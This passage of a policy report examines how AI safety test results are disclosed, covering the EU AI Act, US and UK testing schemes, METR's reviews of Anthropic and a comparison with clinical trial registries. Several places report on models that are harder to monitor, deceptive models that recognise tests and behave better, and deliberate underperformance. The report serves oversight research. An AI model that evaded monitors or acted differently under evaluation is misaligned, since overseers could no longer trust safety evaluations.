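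The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These press accounts describe requests, warnings and preparations, but no completed evaluation under Article 92 and no recall.

### The public database of high-risk systems

The Act's database covers AI systems, meaning products such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 49*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to register a high-risk system before putting it on the market. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. General-purpose models are not listed because the Act doesn't count a model alone as a system. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model is a component, and becomes part of a system when someone adds, for example, a user interface.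 A recruitment tool built on GPT-6 Astra would therefore have an entry, but the model itself would not. The registration form has no specific field for the model a system runs on, though a provider might mention it when describing the components.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists 13 fields for a high-risk system. The table groups them by what a reader could learn from them about testing.

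| Fields | What they say about testing |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details; the system's trade name and an identifying reference | Nothing, though the reference may identify a version |
| Intended purpose; data used and operating logic | Nothing |
| Status; countries where it is available | Nothing, though a recall suggests that something went wrong |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, where applicable | That someone outside the company assessed the system, but not necessarily how |
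| The provider's declaration that the system complies with the law | That the provider considers the requirements met |
| Electronic instructions for use | Some results, such as accuracy |
| Link to further information, optional | Whatever the provider chooses |

No database field records what safety testing covered. The instructions for use come closest. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to state in them the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. This information is useful and resembles what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a model card. Users learn what performance to expect, but the provider doesn't have to list the tests it ran or left out.

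The certificate will often be absent, because only providers of biometric systems need to upload one, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a prototype of the database. Public authorities must add a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. The summary could be valuable to the people affected, but it covers how the authority will use the system and need not describe any test.

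Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that covers their testing procedures and data, along with dated and signed test reports. Providers don't upload any of this to the database. The legislators could have required a short summary there, since providers have to write the full version anyway.

In July 2026, the EU reduced the information that providers must put on the public record. A provider that concludes its system isn't high-risk, even though it is used in a sensitive area, must register that conclusion. The original Act also required a short summary of the grounds for it. The amended annex requires only the legal condition on which the provider relies, so readers will know which exemption a company claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies. The Commission had proposed lighter registration for such systems as part of a wider effort to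 simplify the rules.

### Entries the public cannot see

High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries in this section omit the system's operating logic, certificate, declaration of conformity and instructions for use. Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic, go into national registers.

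The Act also comes close to prospective registration. Before testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions under Article 60, a provider must register the trial. The entry has a unique number, a summary of the test plan and a note if the provider suspends or ends the trial. The Act defines the plan as covering the trial's objectives, methods, population and duration, among other things. With such entries, readers could see that a provider had started a trial and never reported on it.

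Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, however, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see these entries unless the provider agrees to make them public. If a company abandoned an embarrassing trial and did not agree, only officials would see any trace of it. The entries also have no field for results.

The Commission has pushed the database back to the second half of 2027, according to a news report of July 28, 2026, cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. The legal starting date for registration is less clear. The amendments moved the main rules for systems in sensitive areas to December 2, 2027, but didn't change the separate article on registration, which has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026.

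A company could fairly object that it can't register a high-risk system until the rules defining high risk apply. On that reading, which seems the most practical, registration would start in December 2027. The database would still be incomplete at first, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

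Once the database opens, a parent should be able to look up the instructions for software that monitors exams at a child's school. But the fullest account of how a company tested whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons will remain with the company and the AI Office. There are good reasons to keep dangerous details secret, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish even the types of test the company ran.

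### A public taxonomy of developers' choices

Maria Federica Martino Lena thinks the AI Office needs more than access to documents. In a Tech Policy Press essay, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety testing depends on decisions that science alone can't settle, such as what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Code requires companies to justify some of these decisions, but largely lets them decide which ones are relevant and how much to explain.

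One of her examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, in effect assuming that the model could have done the task. This choice risks overstating the model's ability in order to avoid missing a danger. Martino Lena considers it defensible and notes that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but objects that the card presents it like any other technical setting.

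In the same card, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More testing could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone would still have to decide how much was too much. In her third example, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British government testers before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it.

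She proposes that the AI Office draw up a public taxonomy of the steps at which developers have to make such judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The next revision of the Code would require companies to place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it. Regulators would not prescribe the answers, but they could see where companies' positions cluster and which company is an outlier, and ask why.

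One objection is that the AI Office already has access. It receives Model Reports from signatories, can demand additional information under Article 91 and can run its own tests under Article 92. Officials can therefore ask OpenAI why it counted refusals as successes.

However, a request under Article 91 must specify the information required, and officials may not know to ask about a decision that a company treats as routine. With a fixed list, officials would ask every company the same questions, even companies whose reports are vague, and could compare the answers more easily. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would help officials notice unreported decisions, but the teams might still record those decisions differently.

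The objection has some force against making the taxonomy part of the Code, because the AI Office could write its own list of questions and send it to every provider under Article 91 without waiting for a revision of the Code. A private list would solve most of the Office's problem. The stronger argument for a public taxonomy is that outsiders could use it too. Companies would then have to publish at least some of their answers, because the headings alone would show readers only what companies had to decide.

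The proposal also sets no standard for a good justification, so a company could write "we followed industry practice" at every step. Many decisions are partly technical, so companies and regulators would disagree about what belongs on the list. Even detailed explanations of judgment would be of limited use if readers didn't know which version of the model the company had tested, so a taxonomy would work best alongside a checklist of facts like STREAM.

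A checklist and the taxonomy could be used together in cases like GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI skipped the viral-shell test, citing low scores on two related tests. The checklist would record that OpenAI didn't run the test. The taxonomy would group its reason with other developers' decisions about when to stop testing. If a competitor with similar results had run the viral-shell test anyway, the AI Office could ask both companies to explain the difference.

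## What outside testers see and the public does not

Governments and independent evaluators test some frontier models before release, and they often see material that developers don't publish. How much of it reaches the public varies widely, and the rules of one new American scheme are themselves secret.

### The White House framework for hacking tests

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework to test how well advanced American models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials completed the framework, which is voluntary for companies, by its deadline.

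The public knows about the framework mostly through the press. Semafor reported that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, and is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Politico's sources said it would cover only top-tier products from US developers.

The White House doesn't plan to publish the details. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a report by Axios in listing what will stay secret: the companies and models covered, the criteria, the "trusted partners" who may get early access, and the reasoning behind each outcome. The public knows which risk the government is testing for and roughly how long the testing lasts, but not who the testers are, what methods they use, whether they test with safeguards on, or what they leave out.

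Cato argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of the tests. An outside evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, but nobody can rely on it without knowing whether the evaluators are competent and their assumptions sound. Secrecy may also lead people to suspect favouritism when the government clears a model, or political motives when it restricts one, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Cato accepts that some details could help attackers and should stay classified, but it sees no such reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

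Semafor's columnist agrees that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and says nobody approves drugs or cars that way. But he thinks the government has nothing important to hide yet, despite critics' fears. He argues that nobody can certify a model as safe and that most of the expertise is in the private sector. The framework's practical use is to give the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

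If the testing methods are immature, that is a good reason to expect little from the framework but a weak reason to keep its rules secret. Publishing the methods would let outside researchers improve them and would warn everyone else not to treat a cleared model as safe. The wish for early notice is a better reason for secrecy, but it applies only to the results. A government can withhold what a model broke into and still publish its rule for choosing which models to test.

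The US government has also shown that it can publish such work, since CAISI released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. As a result, the public can learn more about the government's testing of that model than about the framework for testing American models.

### British practice and the Commons report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more. It released a report after an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) links to that report. At the end of November 2026, the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards. Some of its other findings appear in developers' reports, such as the one on GPT-5.3-Codex.

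Readers can't tell from AISI's published findings how many tests it has left unpublished. A House of Commons committee raised this problem in 2024. According to *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the committee wanted the institute to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had asked for changes. Publishing those three facts for every model would have given the public a small register of government tests.

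AISI told the committee that it would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. In April 2026, a minister answering a question about compulsory safety assessments said that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

AISI also depends on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos 5.1 from British government testers before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, treats this dependence as a central weakness. The committee found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

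The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Three directly concern testing: no legal power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no required safety evidence before release. Developers had assured MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the report, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

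To close these gaps, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a release. Updates can currently escape review if the developer keeps the model's name. Under the proposal, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

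These recommendations are mainly about what regulators and evaluators can see, though the committee also says the public is entitled to know who sets the limits on AI and on what evidence. Unless the bill also requires publication, Britain could end up with thorough assessments that, much like the EU's Model Reports, only officials can read.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

Two reviews from autumn 2026 show how much withheld evidence can matter. Both concern the *Risk Report* that Anthropic published with redactions in August 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to a fuller internal version.

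In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment.

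Examples missing from the public version led the outside testers to judge one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring of its models, weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have reached the same overall verdict but trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. Readers can at least see the terms METR worked under.

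The November review concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at which its models' help would let it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

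METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". As in October, the private evidence supported the main conclusion but undermined part of the argument for it.

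This time Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily. It let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. According to its statement, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal.

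Because the evidence was ambiguous, readers had to trust METR both to report it honestly and to interpret it correctly. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its work.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had argued against this sort of reliance about six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

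Her argument starts from doubts about verification. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are currently too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Someone has to produce enough evidence to write a standard before anyone can audit compliance with it. This is also a problem for the Commons committee's proposal, because a regulator with the power to verify safety claims will achieve little if the claims are imprecise.

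Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they mostly learn about from public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

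She accepts that no investigation will be perfectly transparent. METR's report on an OpenAI incident included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could.

METR itself said that its November report fell short of this standard. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

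His objection conflicts with the first of Cotra's benefits. Competitors can copy a safety practice when a company publishes how it monitors its models, but they can also copy what is speeding up its research if it publishes that. Cotra's case is therefore strong for evidence about safeguards but weaker for evidence about acceleration, which is the main thing a sceptical reader of an investigation like METR's would want to check.

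Cotra herself went further than METR's review, which called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. She may have been judging a later date, since the review was about the models of mid-July. Because so much of the evidence is redacted, outsiders have little basis for deciding between the two readings.

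### Do the reasons for secrecy extend to scope?

Developers and evaluators give three main reasons for withholding information about tests. Each is a good reason to withhold some of the content, but withholding facts about scope, such as which version the testers used and how long they had, needs a separate argument.

The most serious reason for withholding details is that they could help attackers. ISED, the Canadian government department, warns that a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would give the public a step-by-step guide to doing the same. Test questions about weapons and their correct answers can also contain dangerous knowledge. These risks don't apply to a statement that an outside group spent three weeks testing a near-final version for biological risk with the filters off. Such a statement helps readers judge how much weight to give the result and tells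 attackers almost nothing.

There are two exceptions. A very specific description of a risk could draw attention to a little-known method of attack, so developers may have to describe some risks broadly. A list of what nobody tested could also show attackers where to look. They can test the model themselves anyway, but the list might save them time, especially in the first weeks after release. A developer could give the sensitive items on the list to a regulator immediately and publish them after a fixed delay.

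Trade secrets are another common reason for withholding details of testing. Training data and the techniques that bring out a model's best performance can be commercially valuable, but the date of a test, the tester's name and the state of the safeguards usually aren't. Disclosing a test of an unreleased model might reveal to competitors that the model exists, but this would justify silence only until the release. Anthropic allowed some of this information to become public in METR's November investigation. Rodriguez reports that part of the evidence came from three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

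METR's list of evidence it could and couldn't discuss shows that an evaluator can often describe what it saw without revealing the content. But METR said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without giving away what Anthropic had told it to remove.

The third reason is that developers and models adapt to tests they know. If an evaluator publishes its questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then mean little. ISED thinks evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of their questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, need secrecy, because they have to protect their unpublished test sets from the companies they evaluate.

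A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), an independent evaluator, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless until its release. Publishing a detailed description of a test scenario might make the test easier for models to recognise. Disclosing which risk was tested, who tested it and how many tasks they used is much less likely to do so.

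A developer that knows which risks the government tests for may neglect the others, which is a reason not to publish the list. But this can't explain the secrecy of the White House framework. Cato notes that the companies under evaluation are supposedly the only outsiders who know what the government is testing. They are also the ones with a reason to prepare for the tests, so hiding the list from everyone else doesn't stop them from focusing on the tested risks.

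### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Some proposals avoid an all-or-nothing choice by matching the level of detail to the audience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has done this for tests of biological risk. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three tiers:

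- Public information includes the research question, the models tested, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. It also includes an example question, if necessary with the dangerous parts removed.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, may see full threat models, detailed methods and the techniques used to improve a model's performance.
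- Private information includes specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets. Only those who need it to manage the risk should see it, such as the developer or a security agency.

The table shows where these tiers put the eight parts of scope.

| Part of scope | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| System version | The public, unless naming a vulnerable model would raise the risk |
| Safeguards | The public, through risk levels with and without safeguards |
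| Risks covered | The public in outline, trusted networks in full |
| Methods | The public in outline, or in full for public benchmarks |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks, though developers might publish the hours spent |
| Time allowed | Not mentioned |
| Tester | Not mentioned |
| Exclusions | The public, as general limitations, but without a list of dropped tests |

Even under this cautious industry proposal, most of the scope would be public. The Forum also recommends publishing human baselines, which Google DeepMind left out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and an example question, which none of the three reports in the STREAM comparison included.

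The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. This matters most when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Some experts wanted more transparency about everything in such cases. They reasoned that if the model really lacks the ability, describing the test carries less risk and outsiders have more need to check it.

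The Forum also lets developers move information to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. This protects the details, but people may infer from a missing finding that the result was alarming. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers run 100 biological tests and ten find a serious vulnerability. They withhold those ten findings, plus five harmless ones for other reasons. Anyone who notices a missing finding can then infer a 67% chance (10 in 15) that the test found a vulnerability, compared with 10% for a test chosen at random. Developers could avoid this by publishing the same facts about each test and withholding the same kinds of detail, whatever the result.

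The Forum suggests that developers could share information about specific vulnerabilities more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. The same approach would suit other sensitive results, because outsiders can monitor a temporary gap in disclosure with a known end date much more easily than a permanent one.

### Canada's guidance for evaluators

The Canadian guidance also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix a problem. But ISED says that evaluators should maximise transparency by default and decide deliberately what to withhold, whereas the Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe.

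It also fills one of the gaps in the Forum's list by recommending that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. It recommends that they specify the version and settings of the system they tested, and that they report uncertainty. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 might not be better. An evaluator can publish these figures without giving an attacker anything useful.

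When evaluators have to withhold test questions, ISED suggests that they instead publish an explanation of how they created and checked the questions, a general description of them and perhaps some harmless examples. This would have answered much of Reed and colleagues' complaint that Anthropic gave no sample of its 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge.

Neither proposal is binding, and neither lets the public confirm that a trusted body has seen the withheld material. An attestation rule like STREAM's would help the public confirm this.

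### Three levels of access for evaluators

A report on an outside test should also describe what the company allowed the testers to do. "Independently evaluated" could mean that testers spent several months inside the company or a few days using a chat window. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, says that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

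*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make such arrangements comparable, with each level including everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read its answers and reasoning, with filters on or off, including in versions without training to refuse | Broad topics in the training data, its standing instructions, its safeguards, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
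| AL2, "grey-box" | Train it further on their own data, and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Its settings in ordinary use, and how the developer carried out its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests, and detailed information about the training data | More than 20 business days |

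The main benefit of deeper access is a lower risk that testers wrongly judge a model safe. Testers with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so they may miss a dangerous ability because of the prompts they chose. Further training can bring out abilities that questions alone miss, and examining the model's internal workings may show that it is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

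Companies have reasons to limit access. A tester could leak a safeguard's weaknesses or carry know-how from one developer to another, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could deal with most of these problems by using ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. The problems come from giving testers access, not from reporting what access they had. A company worried about leaks can restrict its testers to AL1 and disclose that it did.

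The minimum of 20 working days comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which treats that as enough time for most evaluations. Some well-known tests were shorter, such as those by AISI and Apollo Research, which had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The White House's 30 days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so its testers would just meet the minimum if they received each model immediately. METR spent far longer at Anthropic, 11 weeks, but it was investigating the pace of research, not testing a single model for dangerous abilities.

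Giving testers more time also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while they work and release a different version from the one they examined. A report on a long test therefore needs to identify the version tested as carefully as a report on a short one.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published information, so they may have misjudged what companies allow in private. A single label can also hide uneven access, since a company might let testers see everything inside a model but give them only three days. Readers would learn more from separate entries for model access, information and time, and a developer could publish all three without revealing anything about the test questions or answers.

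## Clinical trial registration

For decades, companies and researchers chose which of their clinical trials to publish, and outsiders couldn't tell how many others there had been. Medical journals and US lawmakers responded by making researchers list trials in a public registry and, for some trials, post the results there. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Most of them fall outside the US law on reporting.

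### How registration became a duty

Medical researchers have warned about unpublished trials since at least 1980. In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes compared published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with trials that investigators had registered at the outset. The published trials favoured combinations of drugs over a single drug, while the registered ones showed no clear difference. Simes called for an international registry.

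The US Congress took a first step with the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, which required registration of certain trials for serious or life-threatening diseases but didn't require results to be reported. The Act led to ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Sim and Detmer (2005) noted in *Beyond Trial Registration* that compliance was incomplete even where laws required registration.

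A scandal over the antidepressant paroxetine strengthened the case for trial registration. The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, concealed results showing that paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so doctors could not have learned this from the published papers. The FDA later required the manufacturers of certain antidepressants, including paroxetine, to add its strongest warning about this risk, according to an Undark article republished by The Good Men Project as *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. In 2004 GSK settled a lawsuit over the suppressed results for $2.5 million.

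Weeks after the settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that from 2005 its member journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling participants.

Congress went further with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which required the sponsors of certain trials to post results as well. A sponsor is the company, university or other body that starts and controls a trial. But people disagreed about which trials the law covered, and outsiders couldn't reliably check compliance. The US health department settled most of these questions in a detailed rule that took effect in January 2017.

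### What an entry contains

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a minimum data set for trial registries, which now has 24 items.

| Items | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|
| Registry and trial number; date of registration; other identifying numbers | Whether two reports describe the same trial, and when the researchers registered it |
| Sources of funding or materials; primary sponsor; secondary sponsors | Who paid for the trial and who is responsible for it |
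| Contact for the public; contact for scientific questions | Whom to ask about missing information |
| Public title; scientific title | The subject, in plain and technical language |
| Countries of recruitment; health condition studied | Where the trial takes place and which patients it concerns |
| Interventions; main criteria for including and excluding people; study type | What each group receives, who can take part, and how researchers assign people to groups |
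| Date of first enrolment; sample size; recruitment status; completion date | Whether the trial started on time, reached its planned size or stopped early |
| Primary outcomes; key secondary outcomes | What the researchers promised to measure |
| Ethics review | Whether an ethics committee approved the trial, and which one |
| Summary results; plan for sharing participants' data | What the trial found, and whether others can reanalyse it |

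Most of these items become useful when read together. If the registration date is later than the first enrolment, the researchers registered late. If the completion date passed three years ago and the results are blank, the sponsor may be hiding the results or may have forgotten to post them. A planned sample of 400 and an actual sample of 57 suggest that the trial struggled to recruit, so a finding of "no effect" would be weak evidence that the treatment doesn't work.

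Several items in a trial registration have counterparts in AI testing. The interventions correspond to the system version and its safeguards, and the sponsor and funding correspond to the tester and its ties to the developer. The inclusion and exclusion criteria define who the results apply to, much as the list of risks defines the limits of a safety test.

### The primary outcome and the change history

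The primary outcome is the measure researchers agree to use to judge the treatment. A good entry names it and states how and when they will measure it. "Depression" is too vague, but "change in score on a named depression scale after eight weeks" commits the researchers to one number.

Researchers usually measure many other things too. A trial of an antidepressant might record anxiety, sleep, quality of life and days off work, each at four, eight and twelve weeks. Some of these results will look good by chance even if the drug does nothing. For the same reason, a developer with ten versions of a safety test can nearly always publish a reassuring result. In outcome switching, researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data, which lets them present a lucky result as if the trial had been designed to test for it.

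Registration before enrolment prevents that choice, or at least leaves evidence of it. When a sponsor edits an entry, ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier version with its date, and anyone can compare the two. Suppose that in March 2023 a sponsor registers a score at eight weeks as the trial's outcome, finishes the trial in December 2024, and changes the entry to four weeks in January 2025. The registry accepts the change, but a reader can see that it came after the last measurement.

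Researchers may have good reasons for a change. They may drop an outcome because a laboratory test turns out to be unreliable, or they may learn from another trial that eight weeks is too short. The history shows what they changed and when, but readers have to judge the reason. A journal editor who never checks the registry entry is no less likely to publish a switched outcome because of it.

### When results fall due

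Sponsors have one year to submit results after the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last participant. If the primary outcome is measured at eight weeks and the last participant has that check on March 10, 2025, results are due by March 10, 2026, even if researchers follow the same people for another five years. Sponsors can get an extension if the FDA hasn't yet approved the product for the condition in the trial.

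A results entry consists of tables. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), it must cover how many participants entered and left each stage, who they were, the primary and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and harmful events. Sponsors must submit the entry whether or not they publish a journal article.

The law covers trials that test an FDA-regulated drug or device and have some link to the United States. It excludes the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Undark cites a 2021 estimate that the law covers a little under a quarter of all trials.

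### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The damage from selective publication is hard to measure because unpublished trials are hard to find. Antidepressants are an exception. Companies must tell the FDA in advance about every trial they intend to use to win approval, so the agency's files contain failed trials as well as successful ones.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials, covering over 12,000 patients, with the journal articles on the same trials. The table takes their counts from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of similar cases.

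| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| Total | 74 | 51 | 48 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but in the FDA's files 38 of 74 (51%) were. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did. Companies could have created almost the same impression without falsifying any data, by leaving out trials and emphasising the better outcomes.

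*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants, for a total of 105. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Journals published only 25 of those 52, and ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. Another five had abstracts that made a negative result sound favourable. The remaining ten were published without either distortion.

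If both studies counted the original 74 trials the same way, journals published a larger share of the newer negative trials (11 of 16, or 69%) than of the older ones (14 of 36, or 39%). That would fit with registration making it harder to leave negative results unpublished, but 16 trials are too few to settle it, and published results aren't necessarily reported honestly.

Negative results can also disappear inside larger publications. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the 74 older trials and found that 32 had no article of their own. Nine of these were unpublished, and 23 appeared only in papers that pooled several trials. Only 12% of the pooled papers examined whether the drug beat a placebo on the original measure. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 papers and another in 36. Counting publications would make such trials look exceptionally well reported,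 even if none of the papers gave the main result.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Turner's comparison shows what goes wrong without a public record, but it is harder to show that registration fixes the problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known attempt. It examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that tested drugs or dietary supplements against heart and circulatory disease in adults. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin chose expensive trials because investigators publish nearly all of them, so missing studies were unlikely to distort the comparison.

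They then recalculated the result on the primary outcome in the same way for all 55 trials.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials with a significant benefit fell from 57% among the earlier trials to 8% among the later ones (p = 0.0005). Only the later trials had been registered at ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and this was true of all of them.

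Kaplan and Irvin tested other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so the drop probably didn't happen because later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo. Industry funding was also an unlikely cause, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support and companies would presumably prefer positive results.

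Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that their investigators had not declared as the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on how many of the two trials that succeeded on their declared outcome are also among the 12. That range is close to the 57% success rate of the earlier trials.

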